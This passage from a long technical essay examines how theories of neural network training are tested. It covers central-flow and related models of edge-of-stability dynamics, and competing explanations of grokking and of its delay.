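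When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix replaces $\sigma^2$. Cohen and colleagues require that no eigenvalue rise above $2/\eta$, that the oscillation stay within the directions at the threshold, and that the matrix be a valid covariance, with no negative variance in any direction. These conditions also determine the matrix uniquely. If the sharpness would fall on its own, the matrix is zero and the path follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

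The inputs are therefore the loss function (which includes the network's design and the training data), the starting weights and the optimizer's settings. The outputs are a path through weight space, the sharpness along it, the size of the oscillation in each direction and a smoothed loss curve. The oscillation between the valley walls adds $\tfrac{1}{2}S\sigma^2$ to the loss on the valley floor. When $S = 2/\eta$, this added loss is $\sigma^2/\eta$, or 0.01 in the example above.

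Cohen and colleagues' derivation assumes that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$, a condition they took from observation. They fitted no number, but this behavior can't count as evidence for the theory because the theory assumes it. Worrall would agree, since they made the assumption to suit that result. The evidence has to come from the outputs the theory does not assume, which are the size of the oscillation, the loss curve and the path.

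Calculating the central flow tests the claim that the oscillation affects the long-run path only through its average squared size. If the exact pattern of the oscillation mattered, the central flow, which ignores that pattern, would drift away from the real path. The calculation isn't a practical way to forecast the loss curve, because it takes more computing than running gradient descent.

### How closely the central flow follows real training

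Cohen and colleagues measured the straight-line distance in weight space from gradient descent to the central flow and to gradient flow. In the vision transformer run, the distance to the central flow stayed small while the distance to gradient flow grew large. The predicted size of the oscillation also matched the measured one, even during a stretch when three eigenvalues were at the threshold and the individual swings looked erratic. They found similar agreement on other architectures. They also derived and tested central flows for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

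These comparisons still involve a few choices by the analyst. The measured loss and oscillation are averages over a smoothing window, and Cohen and colleagues calculated the sharpness between successive weights instead of at the weights themselves, which they say makes the plots slightly crisper. Neither choice affects the distance in weight space, so it is the most convincing measure. Cohen and colleagues did not say beforehand what distance would count as a failure, but readers can compare the measured distance with the distance to gradient flow.

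They report three sources of error in the approximation. It loses accuracy as the learning rate becomes very large. On some problems, terms beyond the third derivative make the predicted oscillation slightly wrong, and the error builds up over the run. Large spikes in the loss can also make the approximation inaccurate. The last two problems are more common when the loss is cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss mentioned earlier) than when it is mean squared error. These warnings are useful but imprecise, because nobody can yet calculate in advance the learning rate at which the central flow should fail, so a defender could blame a bad result on any of the three.

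### Rivals with nothing to tune

Gradient flow, the obvious alternative, also has no adjustable parameters. It approximates the path of gradient descent well until the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$. Gradient descent then departs from the gradient flow path, which continues into regions of higher sharpness.

Barrett and Dherin proposed a more refined rival in 2021, arguing that gradient descent behaves like gradient flow with an added penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Cohen and colleagues found that the penalty slightly improves on gradient flow while training is stable but fails at the edge of stability, where most of the error arises. It fails there because a flow has no oscillation to lower the sharpness. A calculation for the bowl shows that, with or without the penalty, a flow moves straight to the bottom however steep the sides are.

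Neither side in these comparisons can rescue itself by changing a number. If the central flow had a free $\sigma^2$, a reader would have to discount its closer fit, as with hypothesis B in the earlier calculation. Here each theory gives a single path for each run, and the distances can be compared directly. The run does have to reach the threshold, however. Below it the central flow and gradient flow are the same equation, so a network whose sharpness peaks at 150 can't separate them at a learning rate of 0.01. (A later section deals with choosing such conditions in general.)

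For a short time just after the sharpness first reaches $2/\eta$, the central flow approximates gradient descent worse than gradient flow does, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The oscillations in gradient descent start out tiny and need time to grow, so the sharpness overshoots the threshold before they reduce it. The central flow instead applies the full correction immediately.

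Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, addresses this by giving the oscillation an equation of its own. Edge Flow tracks the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size $x$, which changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(S - \frac{2}{\eta}\right)x$$

In this equation, one step of gradient descent takes a time $\eta$. The oscillation grows while the sharpness is above the threshold and shrinks while it is below. The centre moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, and this average includes the effect that lowers sharpness. The sharpness therefore settles around $2/\eta$ without the requirement that the central flow's derivation has to impose. Before settling, it overshoots the threshold and oscillates around it with shrinking amplitude, as in real training.

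Marion tested Edge Flow on a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, with each of the two losses, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and one seed. Edge Flow followed gradient descent in all six cases. Marion ran the central flow in only one case, the convolutional network with mean squared error, where the two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent.

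Rod flow, which Regis and Chewi introduced earlier in 2026, treats two successive sets of weights as the ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint and extent. In Marion's test, the original version failed at the threshold, and its sharpness drifted upwards as in gradient flow. Marion traced the failure to the equation for the rod's length, in which growth depended on the whole gradient, including the part that causes the slow downhill drift. Before the oscillation starts, that part is much larger than the rest and roughly constant, so crossing the threshold did not make the rod's length grow exponentially.

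Regis and Chewi accepted that the original equation could not get through the transition, so they made the rod's length depend only on the difference between the gradients at its two ends. With no constant to adjust, they had to openly replace part of the theory.

They made this repair knowing what it had to achieve, so its success on plain gradient descent is weaker evidence than it looks. The extension to Adam is a harder test. The old rod flow had worked only up to a momentum of 0.8 on their simplest network, even when they started it well after the transition. The new one worked at the usual 0.9 on all three networks when they started it before the transition. They had earlier suggested that the old version failed because Adam's oscillations stop alternating between two positions and follow a more complicated pattern. When they checked, the oscillations mostly did alternate between two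 positions.

### The flows on the same runs

Regis and Chewi also ran the most complete comparison, which covered gradient flow, the central flow, Edge Flow, the new rod flow and the mean–fluctuation model, which Chodron de Courcel proposed in 2026. They trained a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with mean squared error. The networks had between about 30,000 and 157,000 weights. Each flow started from gradient descent's weights 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached the threshold in two cases and 500 steps before in the other.

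Every flow except gradient flow held the sharpness around $2/\eta$ and stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. On the fully connected and convolutional networks, rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best flow. On the vision transformer, the errors of these flows were within a factor of two of one another, and the central flow was slightly closer than the rest. In a longer run, the errors of rod flow and the central flow grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and doubled when a third did, but both flows remained more than ten times closer than gradient flow.

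The runs rule out gradient flow at the edge of stability by a wide margin, but they don't clearly favor any one of the other hypotheses. Those hypotheses share largely the same explanation, though. In all of the ones described here, a growing oscillation lowers the sharpness. They differ mainly in how much detail they average away.

Regis and Chewi show this for rod flow and the central flow. When only one direction is steep, small oscillations in rod flow obey a pair of equations like those for predators and prey. Let $s$ be the size of the oscillation and $y = \eta S - 2$ the excess sharpness. Then

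$$\frac{ds}{dt} = y\,s, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \eta\left(r - \frac{\eta}{2}\,c\,s^2\right)$$

Here $r = \eta\langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle$ is the rate at which plain descent raises the sharpness, and $c = \lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$. If $r$ and $c$ stay constant, $s$ and $y$ trace a closed loop. Because $s$ returns to its starting value after each loop, the average of $y$ is zero, so the average sharpness is $2/\eta$. $y$ also returns to its starting value, so the average of $s^2$ is $2r/(\eta c)$. Substituting for $r$ and $c$ gives exactly the central flow's formula for $\sigma^2$. The condition that Cohen and colleagues took from observation therefore follows from the motion, at least in this simplified case.

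With two steep directions, the oscillation still follows only one line at a time, but that line swings between them. Regis and Chewi measured how evenly the oscillation was spread when averaged over longer and longer windows, on a scale from 1 (all in one direction) to 2 (equally in both). Over 250 steps the value reached 1.67, compared with 1.70 for the central flow.

### Do the newer flows add settings of their own?

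An oscillation with its own equation needs a nonzero starting value. If $x$ is zero, it stays at zero, and if it shrinks for thousands of steps below the threshold, it becomes far too small to respond in time. Marion therefore added a floor, $\varepsilon$, below which $x$ can't fall.

With a higher floor, the oscillation reaches a given size much sooner. If the sharpness is 5% above the threshold, the oscillation grows by a tenth at each step, so it takes 145 steps to grow from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-3}$ but only 48 to grow from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. A higher floor therefore gives the sharpness less time to overshoot. Marion tried floors from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-3}$ and found that larger ones reduced both the overshoot and the spike in the loss. The oscillation later settled at the same size regardless of the floor.

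For the main experiments, Marion replaced the fixed floor with the size of the gradient at the centre along the oscillation direction. This removes a tunable number, but Marion doesn't derive this formula, which sets a distance equal to a slope. It is better to count it as an analyst's choice.

Edge Flow also has a setting $K$, the number of small calculations per step of gradient descent. Every flow needs a setting like this, and it should affect only the accuracy of the solution. But raising $K$ from 1 to 8 suppresses the loss spikes and changes the frequency of the swings. The frequency matches gradient descent best with a small $\varepsilon$ and $K = 1$, which solves the equations least accurately, whereas the main experiments used $K = 8$. Edge Flow therefore makes real predictions about the existence of the overshoot and the final level of the sharpness, but not about the height of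 the overshoot or the frequency of the swings, which $\varepsilon$ and $K$ can change.

Regis and Chewi also needed a floor for the oscillation in rod flow, but they calculated it. In theory, the oscillation in gradient descent should also shrink towards zero while the sharpness is below the threshold, but in practice it stops shrinking at around $10^{-8}$. They attributed this to rounding. Single precision stores each weight with a relative error of up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so every step adds a small random displacement. For weights of about 0.1, the typical error is about $3.4 \times 10^{-9}$ per step. If the sharpness is at 95% of the threshold, each step keeps 81% of the accumulated variance and adds the variance of a new error. The total therefore levels off at $1/(1 - 0.81)$, or about five, times the variance of a single error, which gives an oscillation of about $8 \times 10^{-9}$.

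They then tested whether rounding or the training dynamics caused the floor. It should change with the precision of the arithmetic if rounding caused it, and with the learning rate if the dynamics did. The floor stayed the same across learning rates spanning several orders of magnitude. When they repeated the run in double precision, it fell by about eight orders of magnitude, to the predicted level, and the oscillation took longer to pull the sharpness back. Rod flow with the new floor reproduced the longer delay. The theory did not originally include a floor, but the floor's value comes from the computer's arithmetic, not from the training curve.

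| Flow | What sets the size of the oscillation | Extra setting in the model | At the edge of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, with or without the gradient penalty | Nothing; there is no oscillation | None | Fails |
| Central flow | The condition that sharpness stays at $2/\eta$ | None | Follows the average, misses the overshoot |
| Edge Flow | Its own equation | Floor, chosen by hand or by a formula | Follows the average and overshoots; timing depends on the floor and on $K$ |
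| Original rod flow | Its own equation | None | Fails at the transition |
| New rod flow | Its own equation | Floor, calculated from rounding error | Follows both the average and the overshoot |

### Limits

All of these tests used full-batch training, in which each gradient comes from the entire training set. Large networks learn from small random batches, whose noise mixes with the oscillation. Other researchers have seen similar behaviour with batches, but Cohen and colleagues treat the full-batch case as a first step and leave a central flow for random batches as an open problem. Marion and Regis and Chewi also used small networks, with fewer than 700,000 weights, and trained them on at most 5,000 images.

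The derivations are informal. Cohen and colleagues assume that the oscillation is fast compared with everything else, and they ignore the small movements of the centre that make the sharpness fluctuate. They justify these simplifications by the success of the experiments. Regis and Chewi have not proved that either of their flows stays close to gradient descent. Even below the threshold, no one has explained why gradient flow approximates gradient descent so well, because the best guarantees allow the error to grow exponentially with time, which it doesn't do in practice.

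None of the flows explains why the sharpness rises. They reproduce the rise because they follow the slope of the network's actual loss, but they would work equally well for any other loss whose sharpness climbed to $2/\eta$. On a quadratic loss, where the sharpness is constant, the central flow makes the same predictions as gradient flow. Nobody yet knows why sharpness so often rises when neural networks are trained, so nobody can derive from a network's design and data how many steps it will take to reach the threshold.

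## Competing explanations of grokking and the predictions that separate them

Explanations of grokking rarely make predictions as exact as those from theories of the edge of stability, which predict a path through weight space that can be compared with a real training run. In the best-known attempt to separate explanations of grokking, researchers relied on predictions of whether a quantity would rise, fall or stay the same, but not by how much. Such predictions need no fitted constant, but they are easier to get right by luck.

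### What happens in grokking

In 2021, Power and colleagues discovered grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data, in small transformers learning arithmetic. The usual example is modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 is 17. There are 113², or 12,769, possible questions. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest, where guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

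*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes one training run of a one-layer transformer. By step 200, the network answered every training question correctly, but its loss on the test questions had risen. The test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalized well.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out what such a network learns. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For every candidate answer $c$, it then computes a sum of terms $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, where each frequency $\omega$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1, while for a wrong answer some of the cosines are smaller. Unlike a memorized table of answers, this method works for pairs the network was not trained on.

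### Two circuits and one budget of weight

Varma and colleagues use the word "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into logits, the scores a network gives to the possible answers before converting them to probabilities. They suppose that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can both get the training questions right. Training with weight decay minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

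where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Once the training answers are right, larger logits make the network more confident and lower the first term. Larger logits also need larger weights, which raises the second. A circuit is efficient if it needs little weight norm for logits of a given size. If the generalizing circuit is the more efficient one, gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit.

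The delay occurs only if the generalizing circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues, following an earlier argument by Jermyn and Shlegeris, suggest that it is slower because it has several parts that are of little use without one another. They built a simulation from two fixed lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. It showed grokking when the generalizing table was slower to learn and needed half as much norm as the other. When the generalizing table needed twice as much norm, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but real networks may not meet them.

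### The critical dataset size

Let $N_{\text{gen}}$ be the norm that the generalizing circuit needs for logits of some fixed size, and $N_{\text{mem}}(D)$ the norm that memorizing $D$ examples needs. The generalizing circuit already answers any new example correctly, so adding examples leaves $N_{\text{gen}}$ unchanged. The memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new example, so $N_{\text{mem}}$ rises. Varma and colleagues also assume that memorizing is cheaper for a handful of examples. If memorizing eventually becomes the costlier option, the two costs must be equal at some critical size:

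$$N_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = N_{\text{gen}}$$

The strength of weight decay drops out of this comparison. Suppose generalizing needs a norm of 30, while memorizing needs 20 for 500 examples and 40 for 2,000. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 450 for generalizing and either 200 or 800 for memorizing. Halving $\lambda$ halves all three numbers and leaves their order the same. (This assumes that the same circuit is cheaper at every logit size, because stronger decay also makes a network settle at smaller logits.)

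The argument does not give the value of $D_{\text{crit}}$. When Filan (2024) interviewed Varma for the podcast AXRP, Varma first said the theory could predict the exact dataset size at which a network loses its skill, but after Filan questioned this, Varma agreed that it gives no such number.

### Four predictions

According to the theory, memorizing should get less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalizing should not. Varma and colleagues isolated memorizing by training networks on random labels, which follow no rule, and attributed the whole weight norm to memorizing. They isolated generalizing by training on large datasets and checking that the trigonometric method accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the seed, the weight decay and the dataset size, then sorted the runs into six groups by logit. Within each group, the norm rose with dataset size for memorizing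 and stayed flat for generalizing.

The results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. The generalizing networks were all trained on large datasets, so the theory depends on the assumption that their efficiency stays constant down to the critical dataset size.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose the skill again, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 questions, then continued training on a small subset, which the networks already answered correctly. Below $D_{\text{crit}}$, memorizing takes smaller weights, so weight decay should push the network back towards it. Test accuracy collapsed, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. As the subsets got smaller, final test accuracy dropped sharply from high to almost zero. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from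 390 to 1,494, with ten seeds each.

Because $\lambda$ drops out, the amount of forgetting should not depend on weight decay. On modular addition, the curves for different weight decay settings almost coincided. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and in most of them the drop came at the same subset size regardless of weight decay. They did not specify how far apart the curves would have to be for the prediction to fail.

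The fourth prediction concerns networks trained from scratch near the critical size, and it depends on a constant $\kappa$ in the simulation. Multiplying a circuit's logits by $w$ multiplies its norm by $w^{1/\kappa}$, so its penalty grows as $w^{2/\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, it is cheapest to give everything to the most efficient circuit. If $\kappa$ is below 2, both circuits survive, with strengths proportional to

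$$N^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

where $N$ is a circuit's norm at standard logits. The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent −3, so a circuit that needs half the norm ends up eight times as strong. When the costs are equal, the mixture is even and the network should reach middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. At least six runs ended in clear semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, accuracy sat near 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. They guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalized fully with more time, in which case the count of six depends on when they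 stopped training.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" acknowledges that its theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking. If no run had shown semi-grokking, the paper could have concluded that one circuit takes over completely, so the result is an interesting discovery but hardly a test of the theory.

The two kinds of experiment also give different critical dataset sizes. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked fell to 70% with 800 to 1,000. If only the circuits' relative efficiency mattered, the starting weights should make no difference. Varma and colleagues call $D_{\text{crit}}$ "an oversimplified concept" because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

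### What the rivals predicted

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had already explained a critical dataset size differently, by the difficulty of learning a good representation. Their toy network gives each number an adjustable position and adds the positions of the two inputs. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training data, the two pairs of positions must have the same sum. Enough such equations force the positions into an evenly spaced line, and the network can then answer unseen questions. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, they calculated that a random training set is likely to be sufficient once it contains about 40% of the 55 distinct pairs, or 22. Trained networks showed a transition near the same fraction.

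Liu and colleagues' theory predicts a number without any fitted constant, whereas circuit efficiency predicts only a direction. A critical size on its own can't be evidence for circuit efficiency over their theory. Ungrokking is a better test for separating the two. In Liu and colleagues' equations, an evenly spaced line that satisfies every constraint from the full dataset also satisfies the constraints from any subset, so removing data does not cause the positions to move.

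Another explanation is that the scale of the initial weights causes grokking. *Omnigrok* (2022) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of weight norm in which networks generalize best. A network that starts with much larger weights can fit the training data while its weight norm is still above this zone, and weight decay then takes a long time to reduce the norm enough to reach it.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks that grok barely change their internal features at first. In this "lazy" phase, a network behaves like a linear model built on random features, which can fit the training data but generalizes badly. Later, in the "rich" phase, the features change to suit the task. Multiplying the network's output by a large number $\alpha$ makes training lazier, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough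 to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay before generalization by raising $\alpha$ and removed it by lowering $\alpha$.

A reader asked Varma's co-author Rohin Shah which rival explanations could have made the same predictions. Shah replied that most of them make no clear prediction. The table gives his verdicts, except for the last row, which is an inference from Kumar and colleagues' account.

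| Explanation | Only memorizing gets costlier with more data | Ungrokking | Semi-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Predicts it | Predicts it | Allows it |
| Difficulty of representation learning | Silent | Predicts the opposite | Silent |
| Scale of initial weights | Silent | Silent | Silent, or predicts the opposite if nothing else matters |
| Spikes in the loss | Silent | Silent | Silent |
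| Random walk among solutions | Silent | Predicts the opposite if the walk stops at a general solution | Predicts the opposite on the same condition |
| Move from lazy to rich features | Silent | Silent | Silent |

If the random walk doesn't stop at a general solution, a grokked network should eventually lose its ability to generalize, even if the dataset doesn't change. Shah reported that this didn't happen, even though training often continued for much longer than the networks had taken to grok.

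### What silence is worth

The reader had argued that only relative likelihoods matter. Shah answered that people with limited time to compute have to work with partial hypotheses, which cover only some questions. Both points are reasonable, and they fit together in the Bayes factor. Suppose ungrokking has a probability of 95% under circuit efficiency and 5% under a hypothesis that predicts the opposite. Observing ungrokking then favours circuit efficiency by 19 to 1. If the rival hypothesis makes no prediction about ungrokking, a person has to estimate the probability from their other beliefs. Someone with no opinion would say 50%, which makes the factor only 1.9. Someone who remembers that networks often forget old skills when they train on new data might say 70%, which lowers the factor to about 1.4.

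A hypothesis that makes no prediction about a result may still be true alongside the one that predicted it. Shah suspects that large initial weights cause grokking in image recognition because they slow down the generalizing circuit. If so, the scale of the weights explains one ingredient of the circuit-efficiency explanation and doesn't compete with it. According to Shah, semi-grokking is the only evidence against the initial-scale explanation, and it counts only against the stronger claim that nothing else matters.

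The experiments weigh most against the bare representation-learning theory and the random walk. But even for these two, Shah decided what they predicted after he knew the results, and he had a stake in the answer. The equations in Liu and colleagues' theory support his reading of it, but its defenders could add weight decay to those equations and might then predict ungrokking too.

### Directions and numbers

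Shah also said that the team had tried to make quantitative predictions, which "fell pretty flat". In a simple network with $\kappa$ layers, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^\kappa$. The team therefore expected logits in real networks to grow as a power of the weight norm. Almost all their evidence seemed to contradict this, including the efficiency measurements described above. Shah said that something else might have distorted the measurements, since memorizing random labels may differ from memorizing during real grokking.

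The power law did not fit these curves even though its free $\kappa$ lets it fit many others, so the problem is more than a wrong constant. The failure also leaves the theory with no formula for deciding between a mixture of circuits and a single winning circuit. The paper does state that its minimal model is not a quantitative account of real networks. But it presents four confirmed predictions without saying how many others the team tried, and a reader would need that count to judge how severely the theory was tested.

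The predicted directions held up because they depend on few of the model's assumptions. In the interview with Filan, Varma called the model's picture of two independent circuits "completely unrealistic". But the argument for a critical dataset size requires only that the parameter norm needed to memorize grows with the dataset until it exceeds the norm needed to generalize, which stays constant. The shape of that growth doesn't matter, so Varma and colleagues could extend the prediction to nine more tasks without fitting a new constant for each.

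Predicting only the direction of a change provides weaker evidence than predicting an exact number. If a rise and a fall are equally likely under a rival hypothesis, a correct prediction of a rise gives a Bayes factor of at most 2, compared with 20 for the exact number in the earlier example of hypotheses A and B. Repeating the test on more tasks helps less than it seems, because a rival that happens to predict the right direction on one task will probably do so on similar ones.

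A prediction that something won't change is much stronger, because it specifies an exact value, zero. Suppose that under a rival explanation, stronger weight decay could move the ungrokking point up or down by as much as a factor of three, and that the experiment can locate the point to within 10%. On a natural logarithmic scale, the rival's range is 2.2 wide and the standard error is 0.1. If the point doesn't move, the formula $W/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ gives a factor of about 9 in favor of the prediction of no change. The overlapping curves for different decay settings are therefore probably the best evidence in the paper, at least for modular addition.

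A numerical prediction can also fail more informatively than a prediction of direction. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) predicts the model size at which grokking begins from the point where the measured times for memorizing and generalizing cross. When the researchers varied weight decay, they could compare prediction and observation in 19 of 42 combinations of modulus and decay. The predicted and observed sizes did not match, although a prediction that they rise together might have passed. Adding the crossing point did not significantly improve a simpler model that used only the modulus and the decay ($p = 0.504$).

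### Later evidence

Kumar and colleagues found grokking in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay, while the weight norm was rising. This refutes the general claim that grokking requires weight decay or a shrinking norm. It is weaker evidence against the circuit efficiency explanation, because Varma and colleagues proposed that for training with cross-entropy and weight decay, and Kumar and colleagues used mean squared error. Varma and colleagues already knew of cases without weight decay and called their explanation incomplete. They suggested that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. That could be right, but until someone measures this preference separately, researchers could use it to explain away almost any counterexample.

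Some evidence still suggests that weight norm marks when grokking happens. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, with the architecture, task size and weight decay fixed, networks grok as their norm falls to within a few percent of the same value. That value was about 49, 55 and 63 for weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3, so it must be recalibrated for each setting. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), by contrast, networks trained on different amounts of data had largely overlapping norm curves even though they generalized differently. The circuit efficiency explanation also predicts that the norm falls as the more efficient circuit takes over, so a norm threshold can't distinguish it from *Omnigrok*'s explanation.

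Results on weight decay are mixed too. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on half of all the questions, with three seeds per setting. Every run with some decay grokked, and none did without it. Grokking took about 13,000 steps at the strongest setting and 98,000 at the weakest, which fits the claim that decay changes the speed and not the outcome. But in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with only 12,000 weights grokked in 20% of runs with no decay, 90% at a decay of 0.1 and none at 1.0. At 1.0 the network learned almost nothing, so it had no working circuit for decay to select. The claim that decay doesn't affect the outcome can hold only in a range where the network can learn and has time to finish, and the theory doesn't specify where that range ends.

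In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the lazy-to-rich account by separating a network's last layer, the readout, from the representation that feeds it. They measured how few dimensions the representation needs to keep the different answers separable. This number falls as the representation improves. On a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, it should stay constant until test accuracy starts to rise. But averaged over three seeds, roughly 20% to 80% of its total fall on the training data, and 5% to 50% on the test data, came before then. Meanwhile the readout was learning in a direction that suited the training examples better than the test examples.

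The strict reading is therefore wrong, but a milder version of Kumar and colleagues' main idea is still possible, in which features change slowly at first and faster later. A figure of 5% is also close to the zero that the strict account requires. Gradual improvement fits circuit efficiency too, which holds that the generalizing circuit grows slowly behind the memorizing one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) likewise found that the circuit for modular addition forms during the delay, not after it.

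Chou and colleagues' result casts more doubt on one of *Omnigrok*'s examples, in which a network groks handwritten digits. *Omnigrok* multiplies the initial weights by more than four and trains on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The representation was getting worse before test accuracy rose, and the final accuracy was only about 80%. The delay disappeared with normal weights and more data. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delay came from a badly adjusted readout and was not genuine grokking.

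Other theorists have extended the lazy-to-rich account to derive data thresholds. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) predicts that features form only when a measure of the amount of data exceeds about 6.0. In its experiments, the network learned no features when this measure was 5, grokked at 15 and generalized with little delay at 50. Including Liu and colleagues' account, which gives a threshold of 0.4, at least three explanations of grokking now predict a critical amount of data, and only circuit efficiency does not give a value for it.

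Ungrokking in a network trained without weight decay would be a harder test of circuit efficiency. Filan suggested the experiment in the interview, and Varma agreed that the theory predicts a critical subset size there too. But he added that dataset size might be the wrong thing to vary if some other kind of efficiency is at work. Unless that question is settled before the experiment, a network that keeps its test accuracy after further training on a tiny subset would not refute the theory.

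## How long grokking is delayed

If weight decay drives grokking, it should also determine when grokking happens, because decay shrinks weights at a known rate. In 2026 several researchers tried to use that rate to derive formulas for the delay between memorizing and generalizing. These formulas predict a number of training steps, so experiments can contradict them in more ways than they could contradict a prediction of only a rise or fall.

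### Deriving the delay from weight decay

Take a network that has just memorized its training data, and suppose that the loss no longer pushes its weights in any direction. Weight decay then multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The squared weight norm $V$, which is the sum of the squares of all the weights, shrinks by the square of that factor:

$$V_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,V_t \approx (1-2\eta\lambda)\,V_t$$

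Let $V_{\text{mem}}$ be the value of $V$ when the network finishes memorizing, and suppose that the network generalizes once $V$ has fallen to some threshold $V_*$. Then

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_*)}{2\eta\lambda}$$

The fictional researcher who derived $C = \ln 3$ used the same formula but wrote it in terms of the norm instead of the squared norm, which removes the factor of 2.

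The delay depends strongly on the learning rate and weight decay, and only weakly on the norms. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, whereas doubling $V_{\text{mem}}$ adds only $\ln 2/0.002$, or about 350 steps, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.

The derivation doesn't determine $V_*$ or explain why accuracy on unseen questions should depend on the norm. It also treats the gradient as zero, which is a poor approximation for AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so even a tiny gradient can move a weight by about $\eta$ per step, and these movements can oppose the shrinking.

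### A formula that needs the final norm

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) replace the unknown threshold with $V_{\text{post}}$, the squared norm after grokking. They argue that the delay equals $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})/(\eta\lambda)$ up to a constant factor.

Their rate lacks the factor of 2. They attribute this to a difference in convention between weight decay and a penalty on the loss, but their own update rule multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the squared norm has to shrink at $2\eta\lambda$. The error doesn't affect a result that holds only up to a constant, but it does affect comparisons with measurements. They fitted curves to the shrinking norm and found a rate of 0.0014 per step, which they compare with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ to conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by about 40%. Compared with $2\eta\lambda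 = 0.002$, the measured rate shows that AdamW slows the shrinking by 30%.

To test the formula, they trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten seeds for each weight decay. They then calculated an adjusted time:

$$\text{adjusted time} = \frac{\text{delay} \times \lambda}{\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})}$$

If the formula fully explains the delay, this number should be the same at every weight decay. It should be $1/(2\eta) = 500$ if the rate is $2\eta\lambda$, and 1,000 if the rate is $\eta\lambda$. The table shows the four settings at which every seed grokked.

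| Weight decay | Step of grokking | $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})$ | Adjusted time | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 1.94 | 625 ± 40 | 1,210 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 2.37 | 530 ± 38 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2.40 | 447 ± 59 | 1,070 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 2.28 | 434 ± 144 | 990 |

The adjusted times lie around 500, about half of what Truong and colleagues' formula gives. Even the closeness to 500 may be luck, because the shrinking rate they measured under AdamW implies about 710. The adjusted time also falls as the weight decay gets stronger, and the drop from 625 to 530 between the first two averages is not noise, since with ten seeds their standard errors are about 13. Truong and colleagues still count the sweep as a confirmation, because the adjusted time varies far less than the weight decay, which spans a tenfold range.

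The last column undoes the division by the logarithm, leaving the delay multiplied by the weight decay. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages. The largest value is 27% above the smallest, compared with 44% for the adjusted times. So in this sweep, the simpler rule that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay works better than the formula that includes the norms.

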